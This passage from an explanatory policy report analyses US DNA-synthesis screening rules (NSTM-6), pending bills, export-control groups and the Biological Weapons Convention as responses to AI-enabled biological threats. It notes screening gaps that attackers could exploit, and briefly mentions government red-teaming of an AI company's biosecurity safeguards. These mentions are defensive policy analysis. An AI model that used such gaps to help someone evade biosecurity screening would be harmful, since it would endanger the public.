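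**Benchtop synthesizers** must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Laboratories may use them offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines but did not require authorisation for each job. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that NSTM-6 covers only new machines, although many older ones are already in laboratories. The White House encourages manufacturers to buy back the older machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require it.

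The penalties fall on the scientists and institutions that receive federal money. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new federal funds for up to five years. Compliance also counts in payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories buy, though Esvelt expects this to create a great deal of work for their biosafety officers. A supplier that breaks the rules would presumably lose its place on the list and its federally funded customers.

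**The phase-in** takes 340 days and ends in October 2027. By then NIST has to write the standards, test the screeners and set up reporting procedures. Endy doubted that NIST would have the money to do this in time, and NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". A delay at NIST could hold up everything else, because companies cannot use a verified screener until NIST has verified one.

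### Private customers and the bills in Congress

NSTM-6 does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This is a serious gap, because a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal research grant. The gap would matter less if every company on the government's list had to screen all its customers.

The policy probably does not require companies to screen everyone. NTI's summary of the rules for suppliers refers to "every order" of 50 or more nucleotides, but NTI also states that companies with both kinds of customer may screen everyone and that "nothing requires it". The policy's wording supports the narrower reading. Officials are supposed to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", and there would be little need to encourage something already compulsory. Esvelt, too, only hopes that the policy will lead companies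 to screen everyone.

Many companies may do so anyway, because it could be simpler to run one system for all orders than to sort customers by funding source. Companies that sell only to private customers have much less reason to bear the cost. The preamble of NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

An open letter published on 3 June 2026, and carried in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asked Congress to make screening mandatory. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies give up little by supporting rules for another industry. The DNA companies' support is more significant because they would have to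 do the screening, though they would also benefit if less careful competitors had to pay for it too.

Bipartisan bills are before both chambers, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law with these features:

- Every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers would have to screen orders and check customers, whoever paid for the order.
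- The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years.
- NIST would test screeners, including on sequences designed by AI.

One of the Senate proposals, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would make gene synthesis screening mandatory for all companies that sell to US customers. It would also require audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, which supports such laws.

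A law would last longer than NSTM-6, which a later president can change. NTI is aiming for one early in the next Congress. Supporters would have to reintroduce the current bills, because bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What AI developers have to do

The duties in NSTM-6 apply to DNA suppliers and their customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that they do not necessarily apply to developers of biological design tools or of the AI models behind them. A company can therefore release a model that designs new proteins without taking on any obligation under the policy.

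The White House took a similar approach to laboratory research in its July 2026 *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an article in which Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, explained the reasoning behind the policy. He wrote that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone involved in biomedical research must watch for risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting them.

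The policy covers plans to make an AI-designed organism, such as a virus with a change suggested by a computer model, if the work would count as dangerous gain-of-function research (roughly, work that makes a pathogen more harmful). Purely computational work remains allowed, even if the software could design new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country that Washington considers a threat. Most computational biology can therefore continue without restrictions, but a dangerous design may already be public by the time anyone tries to make it, perhaps in a laboratory without federal funding.

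Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the research policy's wording is too vague and could confuse people about which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

Washington deals with AI models more directly through testing. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order for another arrangement, voluntary in form, that gives the government access to advanced models before their release.

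Testing AI models before release could catch dangerous abilities earlier than checking DNA orders, and it can cover a chatbot's help with laboratory work, which no DNA supplier would see. But tests protect the public only if someone acts on the results. Biden's order required companies to report their results, and neither NSTM-6 nor the research policy restores that duty.

Some AI companies have offered more than these policies require. OpenAI held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies in 2026, according to the Washington Post. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require the most advanced developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Congress has not passed such a law.

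## Whether domestic and allied measures can do what the treaty does not

Besides its domestic rules, the United States works through arrangements among selected groups of states. The two most relevant in 2026 coordinate export controls and methods of testing AI. Neither has announced a rule on AI-enabled biological weapons.

### What the United States does with its allies

The Australia Group formed in 1985, after UN investigators looking into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war traced ingredients and equipment to Western countries. Its members are the EU and 42 countries, including the United States but not Russia or China. As Brockmann (2025) explains in *The Australia Group at 40*, the members agree on common lists of goods that need an export licence, including pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment. Each government decides on its own licences, but members tell each other when they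 refuse one and promise not to undercut a refusal. They can also block the export of an unlisted item if they suspect the buyer wants it for weapons.

The Australia Group has done little about AI. The Australia Group (2025) reported that its members had discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks", and the Australia Group (2026) repeated the sentence. Neither statement announced a control on AI models. The group's closest step to such a control is a 2021 decision on software for DNA synthesizers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, applies it to software that is designed for controlled machines and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A general model that only proposes a sequence would presumably fall outside this definition. More recent additions concern hardware. The bureau's *Implementation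 of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) added machines that make peptides, which are short chains of amino acids.

The members decide by consensus and meet at most twice a year, so the group can be slow too. Still, Brockmann rates it the most consistent of the export-control groups at updating its lists. The United States still takes part and maintains the group's unofficial handbook on the lists, but Brockmann warns that President Trump's trade policy may signal a move towards acting alone or with very few partners.

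The US role in joint AI testing seems to have shrunk somewhat. In November 2024 the body now called CAISI founded an international network of AI safety institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025 and Britain became its coordinator. But CAISI hosted that month's meeting, and the United States remains one of the network's ten members, alongside Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the UK. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

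The network issues guidance but imposes no controls. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its first joint guidance, which covers matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. A related Canadian paper advises testers to withhold sensitive data on biological and other hazards. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a think-tank report, recommends that CAISI use the network to help test biological design tools.

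CAISI and its British counterpart have done more direct work with individual companies. OpenAI describes voluntary projects with the two institutes that included joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse. These tests could expose weaknesses, but they depend on the company's cooperation.

The G7 countries lead a Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction. According to the Australia Group, the partnership shares information, coordinates action and helps countries prevent, detect and respond to chemical and biological threats. It provides practical assistance but sets no rules for AI developers or DNA suppliers.

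### The case for acting at home and with allies

The most obvious advantage of domestic and allied measures is that few governments have to agree to them. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that an international agreement on AI needs a shared fear, like the one that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a shared wish to act on it. He sees neither of these in Moscow or Beijing at present. He adds that every extra participant makes agreement harder, so the United Nations, with its "diffuse membership", is the wrong place to start. The negotiations in Geneva support this view, since any of the Convention's 189 members can block a text.

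Domestic policy can also move faster. The White House badly missed its own deadline but still got from the president's order to NSTM-6 in 18 months, and the policy should be fully in force within another year. The Working Group began in 2023 and has not yet put anything into effect.

A government can enforce rules on companies and universities within its jurisdiction, but enforcing a treaty against a state is much harder. The Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, complains of a "culture of impunity" because past violations of the Convention went unpunished. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the Convention. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that formal agreements between great powers can constrain those who honour them and help those who do not.

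Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may also spread without a treaty because the US market is large. They estimate, partly from commercial market research, that American buyers make about 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. A foreign supplier that wants those customers would have to meet US screening standards. The supplier would then have reason to follow an international technical standard that other governments also recognise, and trade agreements could provide for countries to accept each other's certificates. Mehta and Hopkins therefore think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

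Some evidence suggests that suppliers will screen even if their own country's law doesn't require it. China has no national screening policy, but two of its large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen. AEI also expects a US law to set the standard for Chinese companies that want American customers.

### The case for the treaty

The Convention has more than four times as many members as the Australia Group, including Russia, China and Iran. A ban on state weapons programmes is of little use if it binds only allies. Although Lewis has doubts about the UN, he writes that an AI agreement without China would have limited value and that unilateral export controls "are not a replacement". He would ask what is needed to supplement existing agreements such as the Convention. He therefore argues much more against starting a new negotiation at the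 UN than for relying on allies alone.

The Convention also gives its members a common basis for investigating one another. When a country accuses a rival using only its own intelligence, others have good reason to be sceptical. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons work there. An international team with access to the plant might have prevented that mistake. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) write in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* that Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine helped bring members back to discussing verification. The Convention's present procedures for such cases are weak, so the case for it rests partly on improvements that members have yet to make.

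UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is another nearly universal instrument. It legally requires states to have adequate export controls, aimed particularly at terrorists and other non-state actors. It does not replace the Convention's ban on state programmes, but it means the choice is not only between the Convention and a group of allies.

### Are states or individuals the main threat?

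People who worry mostly about attacks by individuals tend to prefer domestic controls. CSIS argues that biological weapons now cost much less to make and require fewer experts. The US programme in the Second World War employed about 4,500 people, while in the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make and use biological weapons with fewer than two dozen technical members. In 2017, two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000, partly by ordering DNA fragments by mail. CSIS expects AI to reduce the need for expertise further.

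These examples also show that obstacles remain. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed despite a budget of millions of dollars, and the horsepox researchers were professionals. Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI changes neither the practical difficulties nor the danger to the attacker. As support, he says that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car, but he overlooks the deadly anthrax letters of 2001.

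The disagreement depends heavily on the type of weapon. An attacker who uses anthrax has to spread it over the victims, but a contagious virus spreads from person to person. The risk of infecting their own side should deter most governments but might not deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. AI that made such viruses easier to build would therefore strengthen the case for controls on individuals.

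State programmes also remain a serious concern. According to Mehta and Hopkins, US intelligence agencies have reported biological weapons threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea every year since 2022. Checking the customers of commercial DNA companies would do very little to stop a government with its own laboratories.

### Can anyone check compliance?

A DNA company is far easier to check than a state. NIST can test a company's screening software, and the company must cooperate to stay on the government's list. AI makes even this harder. CSIS counted 63 pathogens and toxins on the main US list of regulated agents, or about 150 items when those under export control are included, and pointed out that an AI design tool might produce something on neither list. CSIS thought this was well beyond the AI of 2025. Lewis notes that by August 2026, US researchers had used AI to design new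 viruses that attack bacteria.

Mehta and Hopkins therefore want NIST to test whether screening software can recognise what a sequence does, which would let it flag a harmful design even if the design doesn't resemble anything on a list. They call NIST's early results encouraging. If the method works, screening will still be useful, although AI will have made it harder.

With states, the main problem is access. Lewis mentions that earlier efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow weapons agents, and remote checks are difficult without the other government's consent. The AI verification system that Trump promised in 2025 might suggest where to look, but inspectors would still need permission to enter, and other governments would have to trust the software that chose the site.

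### Do American rules reach buyers and suppliers abroad?

NSTM-6 has less market power behind it than American buyers' 30 to 40 per cent share of the DNA market suggests, because it binds only buyers with federal funding. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that federal money pays for about 75 per cent of US life-sciences research, but they also list pharmaceutical companies among the main buyers of DNA. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would have the purchasing power of all American buyers behind it, because it would cover every supplier that sells to US customers.

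A foreign supplier could screen only its American orders, unless US law made it screen everyone. Suppliers with no American customers would have no reason to follow American rules, and they may matter most, because an attacker will look for a company that does not screen. Covering half of the world's orders could therefore remove much less than half of the risk.

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, especially in low- and middle-income countries, have no legal duty to screen orders. An international screening standard has existed since 2024, but they note that countries do not have to adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins list China and India among the large markets without a screening policy. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and New Zealand's bill has stalled.

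The EU may soon go further than the United States. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. American and European laws together would give foreign suppliers a much stronger reason to screen than either alone.

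The US government can also withhold research money. Nextgov reported that Jay Bhattacharya included international research "lacking appropriate oversight" in the work that the July 2026 policy treats as too risky to pursue. The policy can stop American funding for a foreign laboratory, but the laboratory may find another sponsor.

### Four buyers of the same DNA

Suppose that four buyers want the same stretch of DNA from a dangerous virus, and that NSTM-6 is fully in force.

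US policy covers federally funded US laboratories better than any other buyers. They must buy from a listed supplier, which checks both the laboratory and the order, or they can lose their funding.

A privately funded US company has no duty under NSTM-6. Its DNA supplier may screen the order anyway, because the supplier belongs to the industry consortium or runs one system for all customers. Otherwise, the company could get the DNA without a check. The bills in Congress would close this gap. The Convention applies to the company only through Article IV, which lets the US government decide how to implement it.

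**A foreign buyer using a foreign supplier** is largely beyond the reach of US rules, unless the supplier also sells to Americans and screens all its customers. If the DNA crosses a border, the exporting country may require a licence, particularly if it follows the Australia Group's lists. Export controls don't apply to a sale within one country. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how design, ordering, synthesis and use can each happen in a different country. Much then depends on the law of the country where the supplier makes the DNA, and the Convention requires its government to take preventive measures.

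A state weapons programme can make its own DNA, so NSTM-6 is irrelevant unless the programme tries to buy from a screened supplier. Export controls may delay the programme or force it to buy worse equipment. The Convention prohibits the whole programme, and other members can demand consultations or go to the Security Council, but they may still be unable to get inside the laboratory.

Gigi Gronvall, quoted by 王, points out that screening also does not cover the many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help no matter which of these buyers caused an outbreak.

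### Does executive policy last as long as treaty law?

Domestic measures have not made up for the treaty's gaps so far. Biden's reporting rule for AI developers lasted less than 15 months, and Trump ordered changes to the 2024 screening framework about a year after its publication. Suppliers have little reason to invest in a costly screening system if they think the next president will scrap the rules that call for it.

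Domestic measures also depend on budgets. CSIS warned in 2025 that proposed cuts threatened NIST and CAISI, the two bodies it considered central to the administration's AI plan. Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts had delayed biosecurity work at the health department, which NSTM-6 now requires to keep the list of approved suppliers.

The Convention's ban has been in force since 1975 and does not expire when a government changes, although members can leave. But the treaty is hard to update. Its members have spent years discussing whether to have a scientific advisory body, while the US government could rewrite its screening rules within months if AI produced a new way to evade them. A US statute would be a useful compromise because a president could not revoke it alone, and it would be more useful if it required regular updates.

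### How the two routes fit together

The Convention and domestic controls are legally parts of the same system. Article IV requires national measures, so a government that makes DNA companies screen their orders is also carrying out the treaty. The Australia Group's guidelines likewise refer to Article III, on transfers. In June 2026 the group's members, including the United States, encouraged the Working Group to make progress on verification and on both of its proposed mechanisms. The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* calls the Convention "indispensable" but argues that technology is moving faster than governments can write rules. It recommends bringing more technical experts into diplomacy to help close the gap.

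Domestic and allied measures are less compatible with the treaty politically. Many developing countries see the Australia Group as a club that restricts their access to technology, and Brockmann notes that China has sponsored three UN resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology that criticise such groups. The more Washington relies on export controls, the more these countries will press their complaints under Article X, which have already slowed the talks in Geneva. Screening should cause less resentment, because legitimate customers still get the DNA.

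The Working Group could sensibly discuss DNA screening under national implementation, one of its seven topics. Zakaria and colleagues attribute many of the gaps in poorer countries to governments that have not yet dealt with the security risks of DNA synthesis. The Convention's members could agree that Article IV calls for screening and help those governments write the rules. This would not require inspections of weapons sites, but it would still need consensus.
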